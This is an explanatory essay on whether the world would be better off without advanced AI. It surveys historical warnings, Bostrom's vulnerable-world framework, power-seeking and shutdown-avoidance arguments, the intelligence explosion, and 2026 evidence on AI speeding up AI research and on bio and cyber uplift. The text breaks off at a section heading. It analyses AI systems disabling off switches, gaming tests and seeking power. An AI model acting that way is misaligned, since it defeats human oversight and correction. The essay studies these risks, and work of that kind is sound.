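# Would the world be better off without advanced AI? The concerns, the benefits and how they are weighed

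## What does it mean to say the world might be better off without advanced AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks which otherwise take human thought, such as translating a letter or finding a tumour on a scan. Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across a wide range of mental work, or is on course to do so. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of the scientists who made it possible have publicly said they fear the result. They and the public mostly worry that systems more intelligent than people may be dangerous, that people may lose control of them, and that people may interact less with one another. But without advanced AI, some medicines, discoveries and cheaper services might come late or never.

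Asking whether the world would be better off without advanced AI means comparing two worlds, and we can observe at most one of them. People who answer yes are often comparing quite different pairs of worlds.

### Terms, and where the technology stands

Narrow AI does one kind of task. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence but can't write an email. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by using tools. An agent told to book a cheap flight opens a web browser, compares prices, fills in the forms and tries another airline if the payment fails.

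Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well as they do it. The same system could do the work of both an accountant and a structural engineer. Superintelligence would be far better than the best people in nearly every field, including physics and political persuasion. Chess programs have had that sort of lead over human champions for many years, but only in chess.

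Alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or users intend. If a programmer asks an agent to make some code pass its tests and the agent deletes the tests, that is a small failure of alignment. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that no later generation could overthrow would count, even if everybody survived. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also counts permanent stagnation, which he thinks would follow if invention ended completely.

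No system is generally accepted as AGI yet, but the strongest ones have improved quickly. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, measures the length of task that a system completes half the time, based on how many hours the task would take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above that. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions and that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best leading model scored about 0.5%. In September the foundation reported a score of 62.7% on its standard setup in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Agents still do less well at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended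 AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

### Three claims that share a sentence

"We would be better off without AI" can mean that the world would be better with no AI of any kind, which rules out spam filters and programs that flag shadows on X-rays as well as chatbots. Anyone who holds this view has to show that even the spam filters and X-ray programs do more harm than good, or that having them inevitably leads to other kinds of AI.

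A more moderate view is that the world would be better off with narrow AI but without advanced AI. People who hold this view want tools like AlphaFold and software that reads X-rays, but not a general system that can do both a chemist's job and a lawyer's. The weakness of this view is that the boundary is hard to draw, because companies that build general systems also sell them for narrow jobs, and a single general model may translate, write software and read scans.

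The remaining claim is that the world would be better off without advanced AI until somebody can make it safe. A person can believe this and also believe that safe advanced AI would be the best thing ever to happen to humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold a strict version in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The claim depends on waiting to produce safety and on people being able to recognise safety when they have it, though its holders don't always spell this out. If no one can ever make advanced AI safe, the claim implies never building it, which is the narrow-AI-only claim.

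Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, it is consistent to rank a world with only narrow AI above the actual one, and the actual one above a world with no AI. Evidence about one claim also bears on the others less than debaters tend to assume. AlphaFold's usefulness is a good reply to someone who wants no AI, but not to someone who wants only narrow AI, because that person would keep AlphaFold. Similarly, a chance that superintelligence would kill everyone is not a reason to get rid of spam filters. Polls about "AI" in general have the same problem, because they don't distinguish between these claims.

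### Compared with which world?

A claim that the world might be better off without advanced AI compares the actual course of events with an imagined alternative, called a counterfactual. Three counterfactuals are common: nobody ever invented advanced AI, everyone stops developing it today, or everyone delays it by some decades.

In a hypothetical case, a disease kills 200,000 people a year, and advanced AI on its present course finds a cure in 2031. If nobody had ever invented advanced AI, researchers with ordinary software and narrow AI would have found the cure in 2056, and the disease would have killed 5 million more people in those 25 years.

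Suppose next that governments stop development today and leave the systems of 2026 in use. Those systems help a little, and the cure comes in 2046, 15 years later than if development had continued. The disease kills 3 million people in those 15 years.

During a 20-year delay, the systems of 2026 stay in use, so the cure again arrives in 2046 and the loss is again 3 million. For this disease, a delay and a permanent stop have the same result. The results differ greatly for any problem that is too hard for people working with the systems of 2026, because a permanent stop leaves the problem unsolved, while a delay postpones the solution.

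The danger also differs in each case. If nobody had invented advanced AI, there would be no danger from it. Stopping today would leave any danger from existing systems, including copies outside their makers' control, and somebody would have to enforce the stop. A 20-year delay would move the danger to 2046, which would help only if people used the time to reduce it. They might, but if safety researchers can learn what they need only by studying more capable systems, they could learn rather little during the delay.

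The comparisons also differ in what they can be used for. It is too late to choose "never invented", so preferring it can support regret or blame but not a policy. Someone may sincerely wish that nobody had built the technology and still oppose stopping it now, perhaps because the policing would be intolerable. When the choice is still to be made, both sides of the comparison are partly guesswork. In the example, the cure in 2031 is as much a forecast as the cure in 2046.

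The verdict also depends on whose welfare counts, which the phrase "the world would be better off" doesn't specify. The delay harms the people who would die of the disease between 2031 and 2046, while most of those who would gain from a lower risk of extinction aren't alive yet. A person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever is chosen. It gives full weight to the patients and none to the generations that extinction would prevent, so on this view extinction is bad because of what it does to the people it kills. Someone who gives future generations equal weight can accept the same forecasts and come to the opposite conclusion.

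### From Butler to Hinton

The idea is much older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" by the future novelist Samuel Butler. He reasoned that human choice does for machines what natural selection does for animals, and that machines improve far faster, so people are making their own successors. He thought people and machines needed each other for the time being, because machines could not feed, repair or reproduce themselves, but that people would lose this protection if machines could build machines without help.

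Butler's letter implies that being better off means more than being happier. He predicts that people will become to machines what dogs and horses are to people, and that people will probably be happier for it than in their present wild state. Yet he also demands that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed" against every machine. That demand makes sense only if being in charge of one's own life has value apart from comfort, and much of the modern disagreement about advanced AI is about whether it does.

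He adds that if people cannot destroy their machines, this proves they are already slaves. That doesn't follow, because people can be unable to give up something, such as sewers, without being ruled by it.

In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a professor's treatise, *The Book of the Machines*, persuades the citizens of an imaginary country that machines will supplant them, and they destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. They settle on that figure after years of arguing over whether to spare a mangle popular with washerwomen. The dispute is a joke, but anyone who wants to keep the harmless machines and lose the dangerous ones also has to decide where to draw the line. It is unclear how seriously Butler took the argument against machines. He told Charles Darwin in a letter of May 1872 that he had only meant to show how a little ingenuity can defend an absurd proposition.

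In 1951 Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, gave a talk for a BBC radio programme called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He supposed that thinking machines were possible and considered what would follow from building them. He expected opposition from intellectuals afraid for their jobs. He thought the machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and would soon surpass human ability. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and he cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He presented this as a prediction and did not say that people should therefore refrain from building them.

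In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described how a machine could do harm without any ambition of its own. A machine that learns can develop strategies its programmers did not foresee, and faster than they can follow. Wiener warned that if a government trains one on a war game whose rules for winning differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival. He compared this to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water as ordered and nearly drowns him. Decades later, the problem he described came to be called alignment.

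Wiener had also asked himself whether he should have kept quiet. In a passage from the 1940s that Radical Notes published as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he answered that he and his colleagues did not have that choice, because the new techniques belonged to the age. He argued that a scientist who suppressed his own work would only leave the field to less scrupulous engineers.

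Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought the choice did exist. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building devices molecule by molecule) because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-copying robot or organism can multiply after a single mistake. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, but Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, so that small groups or even individuals could cause destruction on a scale once possible only for states. Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, which made them harder to contain than anything developed at Los Alamos.

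Joy then considered ways to avoid the danger. He argued that leaving Earth would abandon most people, and that the same dangers might follow those who left. Defensive shields would be as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. An artificial immune system for the biosphere, for example, might attack the biosphere itself. The remaining option was relinquishment, a deliberate decision not to develop a technology that could be developed. As evidence that this is possible, Joy cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He conceded that checking compliance would be much harder for technologies with a large civilian market.

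Joy also quoted at length from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions murderous but said he saw merit in his reasoning. The passage describes people becoming dependent on machines without the machines seizing power. People hand over one decision after another because machines decide better, until switching the machines off would amount to suicide.

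The article had many critics. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose optimism had first made Joy worry, asked in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) whether anyone would tell cancer patients that their treatments had been cancelled because somebody might misuse the same techniques. In a reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid recalled that 1950s enthusiasts had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists had predicted nuclear apocalypse. They complained that forecasters of both kinds focus on the technology and overlook the society around it.

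Joy's forecasts have had mixed results. He thought a breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things from molecules, was quite likely within 20 years, but it had not happened by 2020. His guess that intelligent machines might be possible by 2030 looks much better. The claim about knowledge only partly fits today's AI. Building one of the strongest models takes enormous quantities of specialised chips, though copying a finished model is easy.

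Geoffrey Hinton did much of the work on neural networks (programs that learn from examples, with a design loosely inspired by the brain) that led to today's systems. In May 2023, after Hinton had left Google, Cade Metz reported in the New York Times article *"The Godfather of A.I." Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* that a part of him now regretted his life's work. Hinton consoled himself with the usual excuse that if he hadn't done it, somebody else would have. Wiener had said much the same, and it may well be true, since if one scientist abstains, the same technology probably arrives a few years later. But the argument doesn't apply if everyone abstains, which is what Joy was asking for.

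### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human invention to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is an invention or an idea, and none can be put back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, either invariably or by default. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than caution.

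To show how much luck was involved, he asks what would have happened if making a nuclear bomb had needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would have failed sooner or later, because students anywhere could have worked out the method. Among millions of people, a few would always be willing to use such a bomb out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. The ball was grey because a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but the physicists did not know that when they drew it from the urn.

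Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing something terrible, no mechanism reliably solves global problems, and people's motives vary as widely as they usually do. By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

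Bostrom defines several kinds of vulnerability that could make a technology a black ball. His examples come mostly from weapons, climate and physics, but each kind has a fairly natural counterpart in AI.

| Kind of vulnerability | Bostrom's example | What it would take for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy for small groups | Nuclear bombs from glass, metal and a battery | Systems that coach amateurs through making a deadly pathogen, with no safeguard that holds |
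| Powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | States or companies that race to deploy systems they know might escape control |
| Very many actors each do a little damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Firms and offices that each replace a few human decisions, until people have no say |
| A hidden flaw makes the first use fatal | A physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter | A misaligned system that passes every test its makers know how to run |

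A race between companies is easy to confuse with a hidden flaw, but the two need different remedies. Bostrom illustrates the difference with the fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which the Manhattan Project's scientists investigated. Suppose their calculations had left a 1% chance of this, and ten more years of study would have settled the question. The scientists would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. The disaster would then have come from a failure to coordinate, and a dependable agreement could have prevented it. An agreement doesn't protect against a flaw that no party suspects, since they would all agree to proceed.

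The typology fits AI imperfectly because Bostrom's vulnerabilities arise from what people do with a technology. His main remedies are therefore closer policing of people and stronger governance of states. An AI system that pursued its own goals would be another actor, so monitoring people would not be enough.

A technology also counts as a black ball only if it makes devastation extremely likely by default, given how the world is now governed. A technology with a 5% chance of killing everyone would not qualify, but many people would still say the world was better off without it. The case against advanced AI therefore doesn't depend on AI being a black ball, only a sufficiently dark grey one. Because the colour depends on how the world is governed, the same invention could be black in 2030 and grey in 2060, which is roughly what people who say "not yet" believe about AI.

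Bostrom considers giving up technology in general unrealistic and ruinous, but he thinks it sensible to forgo particular dangerous lines of research and to slow risky technologies relative to protective ones. This requires some way to tell beforehand which technologies are dangerous. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a ball's colour represents how harmful the technology is, and he imagines that the balls have different textures that give the drawer some clue to their colour. He also imagines strings between balls, so that drawing one drags out others. If such a string joins narrow AI to advanced AI, no one can keep narrow AI for long without getting advanced AI.

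A commenter in the online discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* suggested another amendment, that drawing a white ball can lighten those still in the urn, as a century of medicine has made a man-made pandemic less likely to end in disaster. Advanced AI might do this for other technologies, for instance by speeding up vaccines, in which case giving it up would leave those technologies more dangerous. Bostrom himself describes a grim protective use of AI, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones while software checks for signs that the wearer is preparing mass murder. He estimates that this would cost about $140 a person a year, less than 1% of world output. The software would classify hand movements and nearby objects, which narrow AI could probably do.

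## Why might greater intelligence be dangerous in itself?

Most of the inventions in Bostrom's urn are dangerous because of what people do with them. Advanced AI could also cause a disaster that nobody wanted, because a system that is very good at reaching its goal may push people aside to reach it. This argument has four premises: intelligence gives power over the world; AI can become more intelligent than people; high intelligence does not guarantee good goals; and almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and to keep people from stopping it. If all four are true, a highly intelligent system with slightly wrong goals would compete with people for control and probably win.

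Bostrom combined these premises in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith restated them more cautiously in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith limits the argument to systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power. The argument doesn't apply to AlphaFold, however capable it becomes, because it predicts protein structures without making plans.

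### Does intelligence give power?

A gorilla is much stronger than a person, yet the survival of gorillas now depends on what people decide. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019), and asks how people could stay in charge of machines more intelligent than themselves.

The comparison with gorillas needs some care, because human power comes largely from language, stored knowledge and the cooperation of millions of people. One person alone in a forest is not much of a threat to gorillas. Still, an AI system that has learned from most of what people have written starts with much of that knowledge, and thousands of copies of it can work together.

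In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker complains that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a potion that can attain any goal. He argues that a real system has to learn about the world one domain at a time, and no faster than events happen. In a drug trial, for example, a faster computer does not make patients recover sooner. Without human help, he writes, a hostile AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat", because somebody has to build its processors, power stations and robots.

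Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their view of AI on a similar distinction, between what a system can do in a test and what people let it do in the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which changed nearly everything but took decades because factories had to reorganise around it. They argue that even a very capable system has only the money, permissions and machinery that people give it, and that companies can limit these with the monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs used in other dangerous industries. They also expect careless companies to lose out in the market. Waymo, for example, was cautious and still carries passengers in its self-driving cars, while Uber and Cruise gave up their robotaxi programmes after serious accidents.

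Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that hospitals and courts adopt new tools slowly, which makes a sudden takeover by a newly trained system less likely. But companies already let agents run code, send messages and spend money, because an agent that asks permission at every step saves little work. A system can also get human help by paying or deceiving people. Confinement has failed at times too. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions several high-profile hacking incidents by AI agents in 2026. The lesson of the robotaxis applies only to accidents that the industry and its customers survive and can learn from.

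Slow adoption is least reassuring inside the AI companies. They use their strongest models before anyone else does, and they want to automate the building of better models more than any other work.

### Can AI become more intelligent than people?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal. A data centre has neither constraint, so evolution is unlikely to have reached the highest intelligence that physics allows.

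The argument that greater intelligence is dangerous only requires AI systems that outdo people at the skills that bring power, such as programming, planning, research and persuasion. Pinker thinks it makes no sense to ask when AI will exceed human-level intelligence, because intelligence is a collection of gadgets for different problems, with no single scale. He is right that no single number captures intelligence, but a collection of gadgets could still outdo people at those skills.

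He also described the AI of 2019 as an idiot savant, with little ability to handle problems it was not set up for. That was fair at the time, but the best systems can now work out unfamiliar games without instructions.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, expects machines to surpass people eventually. He doubts that language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, will do it, because he thinks they lack a working model of the physical world. If he is right, the danger comes later and from a different kind of system. That matters a good deal when deciding whether to stop development today, but it doesn't challenge the premise that machines will surpass people.

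### Would a very intelligent system have good goals?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a system with more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, have more or less any final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake. His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The thesis leaves open which combinations of intelligence and goals are likely.

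Some philosophers reply that if there are moral truths, a superintelligence would discover them just as it would discover new mathematics, and would then behave well. But a psychopath can pass an ethics exam without caring about doing right. The reply works only if nobody can fully understand a moral truth without being motivated by it, which philosophers have debated for centuries.

Pinker accepts the thesis that intelligence does not determine goals, perhaps without noticing. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes, and he concludes that a very intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone. That follows, but so does the conclusion that the machine need not want to be kind.

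An AI system may know exactly what its developers intended and still pursue whatever its training happened to reward. In the same way, people know that evolution gave them a desire for sex because it leads to children, and they use contraception anyway. This answers an objection to the paperclip story, in which a machine turns whole planets into paperclips. The objection is that a machine clever enough to do that would also know that nobody wanted it, because working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence.

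Pinker's objection counts against the older stories about literal-minded genies. Today's language models usually interpret requests sensibly, and they learn human values from the same texts that make them competent, so their goals and intelligence do not vary independently. This makes decent goals considerably more likely than the thesis alone would suggest, but doesn't guarantee them, and goals that are slightly wrong are more dangerous in a system that becomes more powerful than people.

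### Would it resist people who tried to stop it?

Whatever a system's final goal is, it will usually achieve that goal more fully if it stays switched on, keeps its goals unchanged and has more money and computing power. Bostrom, building on a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, calls this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

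A simplified case shows why many different goals could give a system a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose a system can either shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it bring about any one of nine outcomes. If we rank these ten possibilities at random to represent its goal, shutdown comes first only one time in ten, so nine goals in ten favour staying on. Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). The random ranking is the weak point, because developers train systems towards particular goals, which can include accepting shutdown.

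LeCun and Pinker both object that the urge to dominate comes from evolution. Humans descend from primates that competed for rank and mates, and AI systems do not. In a public exchange with LeCun in 2019, Russell replied that nobody needs to build in such an urge. A robot sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off even if it has no survival instinct.

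I think Russell wins that part of the exchange.

LeCun argued more convincingly that engineers can add objectives that forbid harm, and can correct them as they find mistakes. This depends on the objectives still preventing harm in situations that nobody tested.

"Almost any goal" is also too strong. Suppose the robot cares only about delivering the coffee, and there is a 2% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it delivers the coffee 98% of the time. If it tries to disable the switch, it delivers the coffee unless people catch it and unplug it. Disabling the switch therefore improves its chances only if it is skilful enough to be caught less than 2% of the time.

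Both robots have the same goal, and only the more capable one is dangerous. This is the clearest sense in which intelligence could be dangerous in itself, and it is why good behaviour by weak systems is poor evidence about how strong ones will behave. By the same calculation, it would help to have better monitoring, modest goals that leave little to gain from more power, and a trained reluctance to break rules even when breaking them would serve the system's goal. Carlsmith adds a similar qualification, that the incentive to seek power depends on how far-reaching a system's goals are and what options it has. A system that has to maximise a company's profits over 20 years might have far more use for power than a robot that has to deliver one cup.

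### The intelligence explosion

Butler thought people were safe as long as machines could not build machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, considered what would happen if machines could. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

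Good left out that improvements may get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up the historical growth in the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. So as AI improves, it does research faster but also has more research to do for each improvement.

Suppose AI does all the research, and a system that is twice as capable works twice as fast. Each doubling of capability then takes less time than the last if the research needed grows by less than a factor of two, and more time if it grows by more. For example, if the next doubling needs 1.4 times as much research as the last, it takes 1.4 / 2 = 0.7 times as long, but if it needs 2.4 times as much, it takes 1.2 times as long.

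If the first doubling takes 12 months, the total time in months is:

| Doublings completed | Capability compared with the start | Each takes 0.7 times as long as the last | Each takes equally long | Each takes 1.2 times as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 times | 20.4 | 24 | 26.4 |
| 3 | 8 times | 26.3 | 36 | 43.7 |
| 5 | 32 times | 33.3 | 60 | 89.3 |
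| 10 | 1,024 times | 38.9 | 120 | 311.5 |

If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the total time never passes 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months, however many doublings there are. If each takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, the first ten doublings take about 26 years and the eleventh takes more than six years.

The 40-month figure can't be literally right, since infinitely many doublings are physically impossible. Chips, electricity or the time it takes to run experiments would eventually slow progress and change the ratio. The figure also assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to do work that takes up half of each project, even infinitely fast AI can only double the pace. But an explosion does not have to go on forever to be dangerous. With a ratio of 0.7, the fifth doubling takes less than three months, which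 leaves little time to notice and correct a problem with a system.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and that Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's own systems. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help, and says "We are not there yet". In September, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate calls for some caution because it relies on ratings made by Claude models.

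Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to work out what the figure implies, and the discussion of his post raised a puzzle. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the other half cannot be sped up, then even instant coding would only double useful output. So either AI also sped up the rest of the work, or coding took much more than half the time, or much of the new code has little value.

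Researchers' own estimates of their speed are not much help either. METR (2026) ran an experiment on software developers and estimated that AI had close to no effect on how fast newly recruited participants worked. METR thought the true benefit might be much larger, because the people and tasks that AI helped most tended to be missing from the experiment. It also warned that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey to judge the risk from automated research, and for overlooking that research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automated it.

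By August, Anthropic was saying publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in its private report, which gave a central estimate just below two and described a factor above two as plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was true of the central estimate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

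METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 people for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), dated 5 November. The blogger thezvi quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's own index of test scores has climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

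AI mostly helped by assisting human researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. If they were even roughly right, a twelvefold gain for individuals led to only a twofold gain for the company, as one would expect if other parts of the work were slowing progress.

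The estimate of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger. The estimate could also be too low if automation is still accelerating. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.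 That is a sensible reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's account of much of the evidence.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, chief executive Dario Amodei postponed training of the next model at the end of the month by at least six weeks to improve safeguards, and proposed legal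 limits on recursive self-improvement.

None of this yet shows that the ratio in the table is below one. A team that adopts a very useful tool speeds up once and then continues at the new pace, so its doublings might take 12 months, then 6, 6 and 6. In an explosion the doublings would keep getting shorter, and it takes several in a row to distinguish that from a one-time speedup. METR mostly compared one period with another, on an index whose points are not doublings of capability. It saw signs that some growth rates had risen further and found no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. The case for steadily slowing progress looks weaker than it did a year ago. Thezvi notes that the result surprised many people who follow the subject closely, including METR's own team.

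### More capable systems, more capable criminals

An AI system that does exactly what its user asks is dangerous if the user wants to kill people. Suppose 10,000 people have the skill to start a pandemic, and one person in a million would want to. The expected number of people who are both able and willing is 0.01. If AI gives 10 million people the skill, the expected number rises to 10. These numbers are invented, but they show why even a few malicious people matter once a dangerous skill becomes common. Bostrom's story of a nuclear bomb that can be made from glass and metal illustrates the same problem.

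The best direct test so far is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that stand in for parts of the work of making a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading chatbots. About 5% of the chatbot group (roughly four people) and 7% of the internet group (roughly five) completed the core sequence. The chatbot group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and a combined analysis estimated its success on a typical task at 1.4 times the internet group's, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62.

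That result is good news about the chatbots of mid-2025, which did not make beginners competent at virology. A beginner can read a correct instruction and still lack the manual skill to carry it out. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the models it used are now more than a year old. It also did not test trained biologists, who already have the manual skill and might need help only with one difficult step.

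AI can apply its abilities more directly to computer attacks, which need no laboratory. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and got through 22 steps on average. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The result shows that the model could attack a small, poorly protected organisation, but not how it would do against a better-defended one, such as a bank.

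Defenders can use the same skill. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society should focus on defences of this kind, since bad actors will get hold of capable models anyway. Their argument is more convincing for software than for biology. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers overnight, although a hospital that never installs it will still be exposed. A new vaccine takes months to make and distribute, and some people will refuse it.

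### Does general intelligence endanger the species that has it?

David Klotz argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) that general intelligence is itself dangerous, whether or not anyone manages to align it. By general intelligence he means flexible thinking that works across many kinds of problem, and he judges it by how long the species or lineages that have it survive.

On that measure, humans have not proved much. Our species is about 300,000 years old, while horseshoe crabs have lasted about 450 million years without any general intelligence. Mass extinctions don't seem to have favoured clever animals either. Being small, eating many different things and living in burrows or water helped animals survive the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Klotz also cites research which found that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer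 pregnancies and smaller litters.

His main point, which he calls the existential risk paradox, is that general intelligence is the only survival strategy that creates existential threats to the species that uses it. The reasoning that produced quantum physics also produced nuclear weapons. An artificial general intelligence would also be able to change the world faster than it could predict the consequences, so even a well-aligned one would have the same problem.

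The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because they are a whole lineage, and most of its species are extinct. The human equivalent would be something like the primates, which have been around for more than 50 million years. Klotz admits that his examples have survivorship bias, since lineages that died out early are not available for comparison, but he does not give it enough weight. The evidence from mass extinctions is also weak. No animal alive at the time had anything like human intelligence, so those events only show how animals with slightly larger brains fared compared with those with slightly smaller ones. The argument about long pregnancies does not apply to software.

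Life without intelligence may also endanger itself. Klotz mentions that cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen. The oxygen was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive, and some geologists think it set off an ice age that covered most of the planet.

Klotz considers the most compelling objection to be that intelligence can also prevent extinction. In 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, which less intelligent species cannot do. He answers that intelligent species create extinction risks faster than they learn to manage them. That may well be true of humans since 1945, but 80 years of one species' history is not enough to establish a law. Klotz himself presents his argument as suggestive and does not call for an end to AI research.

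His claim about well-aligned systems holds up better against these criticisms than his biological argument does, because it depends little on the biology. An obedient superintelligence that produced 50 years' worth of inventions in five would draw from Bostrom's urn of possible inventions ten times as fast, and governments would have five years to deal with any dangerous ones.

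## How could people lose control of an AI system?

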